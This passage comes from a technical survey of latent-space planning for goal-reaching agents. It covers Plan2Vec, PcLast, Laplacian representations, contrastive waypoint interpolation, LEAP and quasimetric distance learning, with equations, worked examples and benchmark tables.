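In another test, the agent moved pictures of clothing around a seven-by-seven grid. The autoencoders needed 49 to 64 steps, while the homomorphism method needed about 5 to 6 and also worked for garments that the encoder had never seen. However, the latent grids for different garments didn't line up, so the encoder hadn't learned a shared representation of position.

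### Plan2Vec: storing shortest paths as distances

Van der Pol and colleagues need recorded actions and rerun value iteration for every new goal. *Plan2vec* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses only sequences of images and searches during training.

Plan2Vec starts with a *local metric* $d$, a network that recognises neighbours. Its loss is

$$\mathcal L_d=|d(x_t,x_t)-0|+|d(x_t,x_{t+1})-1|+|d(x_t,x^-)-2| ,$$

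where $x^-$ is a random image. The target of 2 means only "far apart", whether the real distance is five steps or five hundred. Plan2Vec then links every pair of images whose predicted distance falls below a threshold. These links join recordings that pass through the same place. If one recording runs from the kitchen to the hall and another from the hall to the garden, the graph contains a route from the kitchen to the garden that no recording shows.

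The next stage picks random pairs of start and goal images, finds the shortest path between them and trains a second encoder $\phi$ to match its length:

$$\Big|\;\|\phi(x_s)-\phi(x_g)\|_p-\sum_i d(x_i,x_{i+1})\Big| .$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_p$ is a norm, and $p=2$ gives straight-line distance. After training, the agent no longer needs a full search. At each step it moves to the neighbour with the smallest learned distance to the goal.

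Yang and colleagues tested this one-step planning in simulated rooms and on Street View images of Manhattan. They compared it with a VAE and with SPTM, an earlier navigation method that stores images in a graph. The figures are success rates in per cent:

| Method | Open room | Room with a table | C-shaped maze | Medium street map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan2Vec | 90.0 | 76.4 | 80.2 | 51.4 |
| VAE distance | 73.9 | 30.2 | 52.7 | 16.9 |
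| SPTM, one step | 39.7 | 23.7 | 31.4 | 20.2 |
| Random | 3.2 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 12.7 |

The VAE does reasonably well in the open room, where images that look alike usually come from places close together, but much worse once there is an obstacle. The table shows how good each distance is without a search, so the SPTM scores don't reflect the full system, which normally searches its graph and improves when it can look farther ahead. On street routes of about 1.2 kilometres, Plan2Vec examined close to one node per step, while Dijkstra's algorithm examined the whole graph. The encoder never received GPS coordinates, though Yang and colleagues used them to calculate the length of each link.

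Compressing a graph into distances loses some information. For example, four junctions around a city block are each one step from their two neighbours and two steps from the opposite corner. Euclidean space can't reproduce these distances. If two opposite corners are 2 apart, the only point at distance 1 from both is their midpoint, so the other two corners would both have to be there instead of 2 apart. Adding horizontal and vertical differences ($p=1$) does reproduce the distances, which may be why $p=1.2$ suited a street map. No choice of $p$ can represent a one-way street, because the distance is always the same in both directions.

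Estimates of long distances also depend on long training paths. Yang and colleagues left out all training routes between diagonally opposite quarters of a map. The resulting embedding was as good as one trained on every route, but on a larger map it underestimated the distances left out of training.

### PcLast: removing what the agent can't control

A local metric trained on whole images may treat two pictures of the same street corner as far apart because a lorry has driven past. Koul, Sujit and colleagues (2023), in *PcLast*, first train an encoder to drop whatever the agent can't affect. It learns through a *multi-step inverse model* $f$, which sees two latent states $k$ steps apart and predicts the first action the agent took:

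$$\mathcal L_{\text{inv}}=\|a_t-f(E(o_t),E(o_{t+k});k)\|^2 ,\qquad k\le K_{\max}.$$

*Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) uses images that each show several mazes. The agent controls only the top one, and the figures in the others move at random. Tracking those figures doesn't help predict the agent's action, so the encoder can minimize the loss without representing them. The paper cautions that a network design from earlier work separates such mazes unusually easily, so success on them may not carry over to other scenes.

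Predicting over several steps prevents the encoder from merging distant places. Suppose a robot moves left or right along a line and the encoder keeps only the remainder when its position is divided by 3. One step right changes the remainder by 1 and one step left changes it by 2, so a one-step inverse model always identifies the move, even though positions 0, 3 and 6 are encoded identically. But three steps right and three steps left both leave the remainder unchanged, so the encoder has to retain more of the position for a three-step model to tell them apart.

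An inverse model can still discard information that a task requires. Yu and colleagues found that one tracked a gripper but not the rope the gripper was meant to move. PcLast's goal-reaching tests don't check for this problem, because the agent only has to move a point or a robot's hand.

The inverse-model encoder represents position but not walls. When Koul and colleagues grouped its latent states into clusters, some clusters spanned both sides of a wall. They therefore train a second map $\psi$ on top of the encoder, using contrastive learning:

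$$\mathcal L_\psi=-\log\sigma\big(e^\alpha-e^\beta\|\psi(z_t)-\psi(z_{t+d})\|^2\big)-\log\Big(1-\sigma\big(e^\alpha-e^\beta\|\psi(z_t)-\psi(z_r)\|^2\big)\Big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are learned, $z_{t+d}$ comes one or two steps after $z_t$, and $z_r$ is a random state. The loss pulls together states the agent can move between quickly and pushes random pairs apart.

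The formula comes from treating exploration as a random walk. After $k$ steps of such a walk, the probability $p$ of reaching a point at distance $\delta$ is proportional to $e^{-\delta^2/(\sigma_0k)}$, where $\sigma_0$ sets the size of the steps. Random pairs have some constant probability $q$. If true and random pairs are equally common, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a pair is true:

$$\frac{p}{p+q}=\sigma\Big(\log\frac pq\Big)=\sigma(c-b\,\delta^2),\qquad b=\frac1{\sigma_0k}.$$

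This has the same form as the terms in the loss. The argument assumes that the agent can always return the way it came, an assumption Koul and colleagues consider reasonable only over short periods.

Training $\psi$ doesn't change the encoder beneath it. If it did, the encoder might start to represent the passing lorry again, because frames taken moments apart show the same traffic. When Koul and colleagues applied the contrastive loss directly to the encoder, success in three mazes fell by about 8 to 10 percentage points. Success varied by roughly as much between training runs, so the evidence for training the two maps separately is weak.

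The planner then groups the $\psi$ states with k-means clustering and links two clusters if the recordings contain a move between them. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the next cluster on the route, and CEM finds the actions that reach its centre. Koul and colleagues trained the latent states and built the graph from 500,000 random moves in each maze. The two reinforcement-learning agents also practised in the maze for another 100,000 steps. The figures are success rates:

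| Method | Hallway | Rooms | Spiral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the inverse-model encoder | 10.0% | 23.3% | 23.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on PcLast states | 66.7% | 43.3% | 61.7% |
| CEM alone, PcLast distance | 86.7% | 69.3% | 50.0% |
| Search over clusters, then CEM | 97.8% | 89.5% | 89.1% |

The graph helps most in the spiral, where the agent has to travel a long way round to reach a point just across a wall. Planning with five hierarchy levels was 3.8 times faster than with two, but no more successful. On a robot-arm task without obstacles, PcLast reached 95% of goals, while an ordinary VAE with reinforcement learning reached 100%.

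Other training methods can produce latent states that reflect the walls of a maze. *Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Latent Dynamics* (2024) trained a different encoder in the same mazes and found that its clusters of latent states followed the walls only under a Lipschitz constraint, which limits how fast a function's output can change as its input changes.

### The Laplacian: distances from a random walk

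PcLast's contrastive loss compares states one or two steps apart with random pairs, so it contains little direct information about longer distances. Shehmar, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning*, get those distances from the transition graph as a whole. If $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the recorded behaviour moves from state $i$ to state $j$, the *graph Laplacian* is

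$$L=I-\tfrac12(P+P^\top).$$

Each eigenvector $u$ of $L$ assigns a number to every state. Its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is small if linked states have similar numbers, so the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues change slowly across the graph and separate its main regions. Those with larger eigenvalues separate states within a region. One eigenvector is constant and has eigenvalue zero, so the method discards it.

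Take four states in a row and a robot that steps left or right with equal probability. If it tries to step off an end, it stays where it is. Then

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&-\tfrac12&0&0\\-\tfrac12&1&-\tfrac12&0\\0&-\tfrac12&1&-\tfrac12\\0&0&-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},$$

and its other eigenvectors are:

| Eigenvalue | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.293 | 0.653 | 0.271 | −0.271 | −0.653 |
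| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.707 | 0.271 | −0.653 | 0.653 | −0.271 |

The eigenvector for eigenvalue 0.293 falls steadily along the row, and its sign separates the left half from the right. The eigenvector for 1 separates the ends from the middle, and the eigenvector for 1.707 changes sign at every step.

Shehmar and colleagues divide each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue to get the latent state, $\psi_k(i)=u_k(i)/\sqrt{\lambda_k}$. Squared distance between these latent states is proportional to *commute time*, the average number of steps a random walker takes to go from one state to another and back. In this example the constant is 4, the number of states:

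$$c(i,j)=4\sum_k\frac{(u_k(i)-u_k(j))^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

For states 1 and 4, the sum is $5.83+0+0.17=6$, so a round trip takes 24 steps on average. Solving directly for the walker's expected travel time also gives 24, with 12 steps each way. For states 1 and 2, the sum is $0.5+1+0.5=2$, or 8 steps. The slowest eigenvector accounts for 97% of the distance between states 1 and 4, but only 25% of the distance between states 1 and 2. A few eigenvectors can therefore estimate long distances well, but short distances also need the finer ones.

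Commute time depends on how easily a random walker finds the way, as well as on the length of the shortest route, which here is 6 steps for the longer round trip. Two rooms joined by a narrow door are far apart in commute time because the walker usually misses the door. Clusters therefore tend to meet at doorways, which make useful intermediate goals.

In very large graphs, exact commute times become uninformative because they depend almost entirely on how many links each state has. Shehmar and colleagues avoid this by keeping only 32 eigenvectors, which discards the fine-scale terms that cause the problem. A neural network learns the eigenvectors from pairs of recorded states, since computing them exactly would take too long.

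Their planner, ALPS, clusters these latent states, searches the graph of clusters for a path and uses CEM to reach each cluster along it, much as PcLast does. CEM starts from actions suggested by a *behaviour prior*, a policy trained to imitate the recordings. The forward model predicts the next state in its original form, and the encoder then converts it to a latent state, so only the search over clusters runs entirely on latent states.

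To compare the representations, Shehmar and colleagues removed the behaviour prior and reran PcLast in its own mazes:

| Maze | PcLast, no graph | Laplacian, no graph | PcLast, 16 clusters | Laplacian, 16 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 51% | 94% | 62% | 97% |
| Rooms | 30% | 92% | 57% | 96% |
| Spiral | 35% | 91% | 60% | 94% |

PcLast scores far lower here than in the original paper. Compared with those original scores, the Laplacian's results with a graph show no advantage in the hallway and a lead of only 5 to 7 points in the other mazes. More of its advantage remains without a graph, where it scores 91% against 50% in the spiral. CEM looked only two steps ahead in these tests, so the Laplacian distance, unlike straight-line distance, must usually decrease along the route around the walls.

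Shehmar and colleagues also used OGBench, a benchmark for reaching goals using only recorded data. They compared ALPS with six methods that learn policies without a forward model. The figures are success rates in per cent for a selection of tasks:

| Task | ALPS | Best of the six |
|---|---|---|
| Ant robot, giant maze, short recordings | 92 | 2 |
| Humanoid, giant maze, short recordings | 62 | 3 |
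| Ant robot from images, giant maze, short recordings | 55 | 0 |
| Ant robot, large maze, very noisy recordings | 90 | 10 |
| Ant robot from images, giant maze, long recordings | 36 | 47 |
| Moving one cube | 68 | 68 |
| Moving two cubes | 2 | 40 |

ALPS has its largest advantage where it must join many short recordings into one long route, and most of that advantage comes from the graph. With short recordings of an ant robot in a large maze, the behaviour prior alone succeeded 14% of the time. Adding the graph raised this to 93%, and then adding CEM raised it only to 95%. CEM mattered more with very noisy recordings, where it raised success from 43% to 90%, because the prior was imitating poor behaviour.

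### What one false edge does

These methods assume that the agent can move between states that are close in latent space, and that the recordings cover the routes the planner will need. If the recordings miss a route, the planner takes a detour or finds no plan. A *false edge*, a link between states that the agent can't move between, does more damage because the planner may take it as a shortcut.

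Suppose twenty places lie along a corridor that bends back on itself, so that places 1 and 20 are on opposite sides of a thin wall. The real route between them has 19 steps, but if the local metric mistakenly links them, the graph gives a route of one step. In all, the false link produces wrong shortest routes for every pair of places more than 10 steps apart, which is 45 of the 190 pairs. A shortest-path search makes such errors worse because it selects whichever links make a route look short.

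Even an accurate local metric can produce many false edges because it judges so many pairs. A thousand images form 499,500 pairs, so wrongly linking 1% of them would add almost 5,000 edges. Yang and colleagues call these false edges "worm-holes" and acknowledge that Plan2Vec is sensitive to them. Their local metric was over 97% accurate in the simulated rooms and 92.4% accurate on images of a rope. Some later graphs rely even more heavily on inferred links. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) adds a graph to an existing JEPA planner. In one maze, this graph uses about 2 million links based on latent closeness and 194,000 from recorded moves.

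PcLast removes rare links by ranking each cluster's outgoing moves by frequency and keeping the most common ones until they cover at least 90% of the total. If the shares are 60%, 25%, 10% and 5%, it keeps the first three and drops the last. The dropped link might be a clustering error, or it might be a narrow door that random movement rarely passes through. *Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration* (2023) instead removes links that span long distances, where its estimates are least accurate, and reports that some bad links can survive when data are sparse.

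The Laplacian distance is less sensitive to a rare false edge because it counts every route, weighted by how often the walker uses it. In the four-state example, if errors in the data make 1% of the moves from each end appear to jump to the other end, the squared latent distance between the ends falls only from 6 to 5.66, while the shortest path falls from three links to one. ALPS still searches a graph of clusters, so it prunes rare links as PcLast does.

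The Laplacian averages $P$ with its transpose, which also creates false edges by turning every one-way move into a two-way link. Some OGBench mazes have teleporters that send the agent to a random exit, one of which is a dead end. Shehmar and colleagues found that ALPS puts the entrances and exits in the same cluster, which draws the agent towards the teleporters despite the risk of getting trapped. With short recordings of a point robot, ALPS reached only 13% of goals in this maze, compared with 44% for the best other method.

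Covering the routes is much harder with several objects. If one cube can be in 100 places, two cubes have 10,000 arrangements. In the Laplacian, the same movement of one cube counts as a different route for every position of the other. Shehmar and colleagues give this as the reason for the 2% success rate with two cubes. The symbolic models of Konidaris and colleagues avoid the problem by recording which variables each skill changes, so a plan for one object can ignore the others. Shehmar and colleagues suggest splitting the latent space in a similar way but haven't tested it.

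## Contrastive learning and straight-line waypoints

PcLast and the Laplacian planner search a graph to find intermediate goals. Eysenbach, Myers and colleagues (2024) instead calculate them with a formula in *Inference via Interpolation*. They train an encoder on recorded sequences of states, then show that, under three assumptions, the latent states between a start and a goal follow a Gaussian distribution with a known mean. In the simplest case, that mean lies on the straight line from start to goal. Causal InfoGAN also plans along straight lines, but only because its transition model was built with Gaussian steps.

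### Telling later states from random ones

*Temporal contrastive learning* pairs a state $x$ from a recording with a later state $x^+$ from the same recording. The gap between them is $t$ steps with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, so it averages nine steps if $\gamma=0.9$. Training needs no rewards or action labels.

The encoder maps each state to a latent state $z=E(x)$ of $k$ numbers, and a learned matrix $A$ turns $z$ into a prediction of a later latent state. The score for a pair of states depends on how close the prediction comes:

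$$s(x,x')=\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12\|A\,E(x)-E(x')\|^2\big).$$

In a batch of $B$ true pairs, training raises the score of each true pair relative to mismatched ones:

$$\max_{E,A}\;\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\log\frac{s(x_i,x_i^+)}{\sum_{j\ne i}s(x_i,x_j^+)}+\log\frac{s(x_i,x_i^+)}{\sum_{j\ne i}s(x_j,x_i^+)}\right].$$

The first term matches each state to its own later state, and the second matches each later state to its own earlier state. Without $A$, the score would be the same in both directions, so climbing a mountain would score the same as sledding down it.

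If training succeeds completely, the score estimates a ratio of probabilities:

$$s(x_0,x)=\frac{1}{C}\cdot\frac{p(x\text{ comes later}\mid x_0)}{p(x)} ,$$

where $C$ is a constant. Suppose a doorway accounts for 2% of all recorded states but 10% of the states that follow a certain hallway. The ratio is then 5. It is not itself a distance, although contrastive successor distances are derived from it.

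The encoder can discard any detail that doesn't affect this ratio, so it doesn't need to reconstruct the observation. But it can also learn too little, as *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning* (2025) finds in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. The walls differ between levels but never move, so an encoder can match states from the same level by their walls without learning how the boxes move.

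### The three assumptions

The derivation assumes that the score equals the ratio above, with the same $C$ for every pair. This is the optimum for an unlimited batch size and a perfectly flexible network, but real training only approximates it.

It also assumes that the latent states of the whole dataset follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance $c$ in every direction. Training limits their average squared length to $c$ per dimension, while the mismatched pairs push them apart. A Gaussian is the most spread-out distribution within that limit, as measured by entropy. Eysenbach and colleagues give this as a reason to expect a Gaussian, but they don't prove that training produces one.

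Finally, the start, waypoints and goal must form a Markov chain, which means that once a waypoint is known, the start gives no further information about the goal. This can fail when each state is a single camera image, because the image leaves out velocity.

### Deriving the waypoint

Consider first a single leg from a known latent state $z_0$ to a later one $z'$. Multiplying the ratio by the overall probability of $z'$ gives

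$$p(z'\mid z_0)\;\propto\; e^{-\|z'\|^2/2c}\;e^{-\|Az_0-z'\|^2/2}.$$

Both factors are Gaussian in $z'$, so their product is too. Completing the square gives a mean of $rAz_0$ and a variance of $r$ in every direction, where $r=c/(c+1)$ is the *shrinkage factor*.

Now add a goal $z_g$ and look for the waypoint $z_w$ between them. By the Markov assumption, its probability is proportional to $p(z_w\mid z_0)\,p(z_g\mid z_w)$, or

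$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2r}\big(\|z_w-rAz_0\|^2+\|z_g-rAz_w\|^2\big)\Big).$$

Collecting the terms in $z_w$ gives another Gaussian, with covariance $\Sigma$ and mean $\mu$:

$$\Sigma^{-1}=rA^\top A+\frac1r I,\qquad \mu=\Sigma\,(Az_0+A^\top z_g).$$

This is the paper's theorem for one waypoint. If $A$ is the identity, $\Sigma^{-1}$ is $(r+1/r)I$ and the most likely waypoint is

$$\mu=\frac{r}{1+r^2}\,(z_0+z_g).$$

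| Limit $c$ | Shrinkage $r$ | Most likely waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | $0.0099\,(z_0+z_g)$ |
| 1 | 0.5 | $0.4\,(z_0+z_g)$ |
| 10 | 0.909 | $0.498\,(z_0+z_g)$ |
| Very large | Close to 1 | Close to $0.5\,(z_0+z_g)$ |

For a start at (0, 2) and a goal at (2, 0), $c=1$ puts the waypoint at (0.8, 0.8), while a very large $c$ puts it at the midpoint, (1, 1). A small $c$ pulls the waypoint towards the origin, where latent states are most common.

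The value 0.4 is less certain than the midpoint because the first two assumptions can't both hold exactly. If $C$ is the same for every pair, the score averaged over all recorded states must be the same for every start. But with Gaussian latent states, this average is lower for starts whose prediction $Az_0$ lies far from the origin. The proof in effect rescales each one-leg distribution so that its probabilities sum to one. Without that rescaling on the second leg, the factor would be $r/(1+r)$, which is one third at $c=1$ instead of 0.4. Both factors approach one half as $c$ grows.

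### Several waypoints

The same argument shows that any number of waypoints are jointly Gaussian. Their means solve a system of linear equations in which each waypoint depends only on its two neighbours, so the planner needs no search. With $A=I$, each waypoint is $r/(1+r^2)$ times the sum of its neighbours. For large $c$, the waypoints are evenly spaced along a straight line. For $c=1$ and three waypoints, the middle one is $0.235\,(z_0+z_g)$, less than half the straight-line midpoint of $0.5\,(z_0+z_g)$.

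If $A$ is a rotation, the latent state also turns with each leg. For large $c$, the mean of waypoint $i$ out of $n$ is

$$\mu_i=(1-\lambda)\,A^{i}z_0+\lambda\,A^{-(n+1-i)}z_g,\qquad \lambda=\frac{i}{n+1}.$$

The paper's printed formula applies $A$ and its inverse only once each, which is correct for one waypoint or when $A=I$, but not in general.

Adding waypoints also makes the planned journey longer, rather than dividing the same journey more finely, because each leg has its own random length, averaging nine steps if $\gamma=0.9$. The user has to choose a suitable number of waypoints in advance.

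### From waypoints to actions

A waypoint is a latent vector, not a motor command, so Eysenbach and colleagues match each waypoint to the held-out recorded state with the closest encoding. In a two-dimensional maze, a proportional controller then moves the agent toward each of these states in turn, pushing harder when the state is farther away.

On its own, this controller reached nearby goals but only 18% of the most difficult ones. Following the waypoints raised that to 84%. There was no such improvement with encodings from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the linear compression that best reconstructs the data, or from VIP, which learns temporal distances without reconstruction. The VIP result suggests that an encoding can contain information about travel time without making straight lines useful for planning.

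The higher-dimensional tests used recordings of a robot hand opening a door (39 numbers per observation) and hammering a nail (46). Given the first and last observations of a held-out recording, the method filled in the states between them. On the door task, its waypoints were closer to the real observations than those from PCA, VIP or interpolation between the raw observations. The paper shows the door task's errors only in a chart, with error bars over 500 recordings, and reports that the hammer results support the same conclusion. No controller followed the plans, so these tests don't show whether a robot could complete either task.

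In *Stabilizing Contrastive RL*, Zheng, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison with images of a simulated robot arm that had to push a block and open a drawer. They interpolated between the start and goal in several latent spaces and retrieved the nearest real images. With a variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstruction, the images looked realistic but the block moved without the arm touching it. With the contrastive encoder, the arm first moved away from its final position to reach the block. The contrastive encoder's images also followed the order of a real attempt more closely than those from the autoencoder or from blending pixels.

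That encoder used a different contrastive loss and had no Gaussian constraint, so the result supports interpolation in practice but doesn't test the theorem. Zheng and colleagues trained a policy alongside the encoder, and it didn't need the waypoints for control. Adding a separate subgoal planner made the policy perform worse.

### Likely routes and short routes

Eysenbach and colleagues use "planning" to mean inferring the states between two given states, not finding the best route. They also apply the formula to share prices, where there is no route to optimise, and fill in 100 days of prices from the first and last.

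The inferred states are those that were likely under the behaviour that produced the data. Suppose a robot took a 15-step route to the goal in 90% of its recordings and a 10-step route in the other 10%. With $\gamma=0.99$, a waypoint drawn from the true distribution lies on the longer route about 93% of the time. Discounting slightly favours the shorter route, but the robot took the longer one far more often, and the longer one also contains more possible waypoints.

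A Gaussian also has only one peak. If some recorded trajectories pass an obstacle on one side and some on the other, the Gaussian's mean can land on the obstacle. The same averaging problem led Yu and colleagues to model a distribution over action sequences.

In *MoMo*, Syed, Parimi and Williams (2026) address part of this problem by letting the user choose between cautious and risky routes. They label each recording with a risk level from 0 to 1, and this level adjusts both the encoder and $A$. In six simulated environments with up to 57 numbers per observation, higher levels generally produced riskier plans (rank correlations from 0.82 to 1.00). The recordings had to include both cautious and risky behaviour.

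### Points on the line that match no observation

Even if the start and goal encode real observations, the point halfway between them may not. Most vectors drawn from a Gaussian with many dimensions have similar lengths, but the midpoint of two unrelated vectors has on average half their squared length. About 26% of encoded states would be at least that short with 4 latent dimensions, but only about 2% with the 24 that Syed and colleagues use for a four-legged robot.

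Looking up the nearest recorded state always returns a real observation, but that observation may be far from the waypoint. Syed and colleagues warn that where the held-out data are sparse, a safe latent waypoint can be matched to an unsafe state. The lookup also doesn't check whether the controller can travel between consecutive states, so where there is a gap in the data, they can be on opposite sides of a wall.

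In *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, Park, Son and colleagues (2026) present C-Slerp, which keeps every latent state on a sphere of radius 1 and interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line, so waypoints no longer become too short. C-Slerp assumes that latent states are spread evenly over the sphere. If they are, the average score is the same for every start, which also removes the conflict between the first two assumptions.

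C-Slerp chooses the number of waypoints by comparing the goal with the predicted direction after one leg, two legs and so on. A learned policy then takes a latent waypoint as its target, without looking up a recorded state. The policy pursues the farthest waypoint that appears reachable according to its own score. The agent collects new data as it learns, so it isn't limited to a fixed set of recordings.

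The agent learned to build towers of up to eight cubes without rewards or demonstrations. It was also the only one of six methods to succeed on every stacking task that required a gripper. It made little progress on the eight-cube tower when the number of waypoints was fixed. Fixing the learned rotation to the identity makes the score the same in both directions and gives the simplest waypoint formula, but it prevented successful learning in the tasks tested. All these experiments used simulation and numerical state readings, so they don't show whether the method works from camera images.

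## Temporal distances that obey the triangle inequality

A formula for waypoints can produce ones that a controller can't travel between. Training a policy to reach many goals usually also produces a *value function*, which predicts how well the policy will do from a given state and so can be used to check whether it can get from each waypoint to the next. *Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies* (Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues, 2019) builds a planner called LEAP on this idea.

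LEAP splits a long task into short legs. Its value function $V(s,g,t)$ is minus the distance that will remain to $g$ after the policy has tried to reach it for $t$ steps, so a value of zero means that the policy arrives in time. The cross-entropy method (CEM) then looks for the subgoals $g_1,\dots,g_K$ that make the worst leg as good as possible:

$$\min_{g_1,\dots,g_K}\;\max\big\{|V(s,g_1,t_1)|,\;|V(g_1,g_2,t_2)|,\;\dots,\;|V(g_K,g,t_{K+1})|\big\}.$$

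LEAP's subgoals are images. When Nasiriany and colleagues searched over pixels directly, the planner found meaningless images that the value function rated highly. LEAP therefore searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder and penalises improbable latent states. It relies on reconstruction even during planning, because it decodes each candidate subgoal into an image before scoring it.

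In one simulated task, a robot arm had to push a puck to a target and then move its hand elsewhere. With three subgoals 25 steps apart, LEAP got the puck within 10 centimetres of the target after 400,000 steps of practice. The next best method needed five times as much practice. The same short-range policy did poorly without subgoals.

LEAP has to search because its value function covers only short parts of a route. A distance that was accurate over the whole route would make much of that search unnecessary, and several later methods try to learn one by building in the triangle inequality, which shortest-path distances satisfy.

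### Why travel costs form a quasimetric

Let $d^*(s,g)$ be the lowest total cost of getting from $s$ to $g$, such as the number of steps. It is never negative, and $d^*(s,s)=0$. It also obeys the triangle inequality,

$$d^*(s,g)\le d^*(s,w)+d^*(w,g),$$

because going through $w$ is one way of reaching $g$, and the best way can't cost more. These properties define a *quasimetric*, the kind of distance that one-way doors require.

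The triangle inequality can fail when a policy doesn't take the best route. Suppose a policy moves from state 1 to state 2 when its goal is 2, and from 2 to 3 when its goal is 3, but stays in state 1 when its goal is 3. Its distance from 1 to 3 is infinite, although the distance from 1 to 2 is one step and so is the distance from 2 to 3.

Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023) prove in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* that, conversely, every quasimetric is the optimal cost in some environment. Given a quasimetric $d$, let an agent jump from any state $s$ to any other state $s'$ at a cost of $d(s,s')$. The triangle inequality guarantees that no detour costs less than the direct jump, so the optimal cost is $d$. Because every optimal cost is also a quasimetric, restricting a network to quasimetrics excludes no possible environment.

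### Four states in a ring

Euclidean distance can fail even if every move is reversible, as in the Plan2Vec example of four junctions around a city block. If the junctions are numbered 1 to 4 in order around the block, neighbours are 1 step apart and opposite junctions are 2 steps apart. To match these distances, a Euclidean latent space would have to place junctions 2 and 4 both at the midpoint of 1 and 3, although they are 2 steps apart. This is true in any number of dimensions, so a longer latent vector doesn't help.

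A square with sides of length 1 gets the single steps right but puts opposite corners only 1.41 apart. No other arrangement with steps of at most 1 can make both diagonals longer, because the squared diagonals of a quadrilateral never add up to more than its squared sides.

### A network that can't break the inequality

The *metric residual network* (MRN) computes two vectors for each state, $h$ and $k$, and combines them as

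$$d(x,y)=\max_i\,\max\big(0,\;h_i(x)-h_i(y)\big)+\|k(x)-k(y)\| .$$

The second term is Euclidean distance. The first can differ by direction because it counts only the coordinates in which $h_i(x)$ exceeds $h_i(y)$. For any third state $w$, the difference $h_i(x)-h_i(y)$ is the sum of $h_i(x)-h_i(w)$ and $h_i(w)-h_i(y)$. These are no larger than the first terms of the distances from $x$ to $w$ and from $w$ to $y$, respectively, so the first term obeys the triangle inequality. The Euclidean term does too, and therefore so does the sum of the two terms. This holds for any weights, even before training.

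To see that the first term is flexible enough, make the ring one-way, so that the agent can only go from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4 and back to 1. Let $h$ list the cost of reaching each state, and set $k$ to zero:

| State | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $h_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

From 1 to 2 the differences are −3, 1, 1 and 1, which gives a distance of 1. From 2 to 1 they are 3, −1, −1 and −1, which gives 3. Both distances are correct. The same method works for any finite set of states with finite costs, because the triangle inequality means that no difference can exceed the true distance, and the difference in the destination's coordinate equals it.

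### Quasimetric RL: pushing states apart

Wang and colleagues train a quasimetric network with an objective they call Quasimetric RL (QRL). It makes the average distance between random states as large as possible, while limiting the distance across each recorded step to the cost of that step:

$$\max_d\;\mathbb E_{s,g}\big[d(s,g)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(s,s')\le \text{cost}(s,s')\ \text{ for every recorded step.}$$

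By the triangle inequality, $d(s,g)$ can't exceed the lowest total cost of any recorded route from $s$ to $g$. The true distance $d^*$ meets every constraint and equals this limit for every pair, so it is the solution. Wang and colleagues compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains, where the shortest chain limits how far apart they can get. On the two-way ring, this objective would give opposite states a distance of 2 with a quasimetric network, but only 1.41 with a Euclidean one.

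The proof assumes that actions have predictable results and that the data cover the environment. If no recorded route joins two states, nothing limits the distance between them. In practice, training gives less weight to distances that are already large and enforces the step limits only on average.

Wang and colleagues tested QRL on MountainCar, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. They used recordings of random driving and scored each method on nine different goals, with 100 for a planner that knew the true dynamics:

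| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| QRL | 85.6 |
| QRL objective with Euclidean distance | 73.3 |
| Q-learning with a quasimetric network | 85.5 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 22.1 |

Q-learning, a standard algorithm that updates each value estimate from the next one, did as well as QRL once it had a quasimetric network, so the architecture matters more than the objective here. The objective mattered more on simulated robot-arm tasks, where a standard algorithm with a quasimetric network was among the worst methods. QRL learned quickly on those tasks from both images and numerical states.

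QRL can also learn a latent forward model, and the triangle inequality limits how much the model's errors affect distance estimates. If the learned distance between the predicted and true next states is at most $\delta$ in both directions, the estimated distance to *any* goal changes by at most $\delta$. A small squared error in an arbitrary latent space does not guarantee this.

### Distances when outcomes are random

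Suppose a teleporter sends a robot to its goal 10% of the time and otherwise drops it into a pit it can't leave. A single recording of a successful teleport is enough for the ideal QRL objective to place the goal one step away. The average number of steps isn't useful either, because it is infinite whether the teleporter works 10% or 90% of the time.

Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, define a distance that handles such cases. Let $P^\pi_\gamma(g\mid s)$ be the probability that a robot starting at $s$ and following policy $\pi$ is at $g$ at a random later time, with later times discounted by $\gamma$. Their *successor distance* is

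$$d_{\text{SD}}(s,g)=\min_\pi\,\log\frac{P^\pi_\gamma(g\mid g)}{P^\pi_\gamma(g\mid s)} .$$

Once the robot first reaches $g$, its future is the same as if it had started there. The ratio therefore depends only on the arrival time $T$, and the definition becomes $d_{\text{SD}}(s,g)=-\log\max_\pi\mathbb E[\gamma^{T}]$. If the robot always arrives in exactly $n$ steps, the distance is $n\log(1/\gamma)$.

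With $\gamma=0.9$, the teleporter that works 90% of the time gives $\mathbb E[\gamma^T]=0.9\times0.9=0.81$, the same discount as two certain steps. The one that works 10% of the time gives 0.09, the same discount as about 22.9 certain steps.

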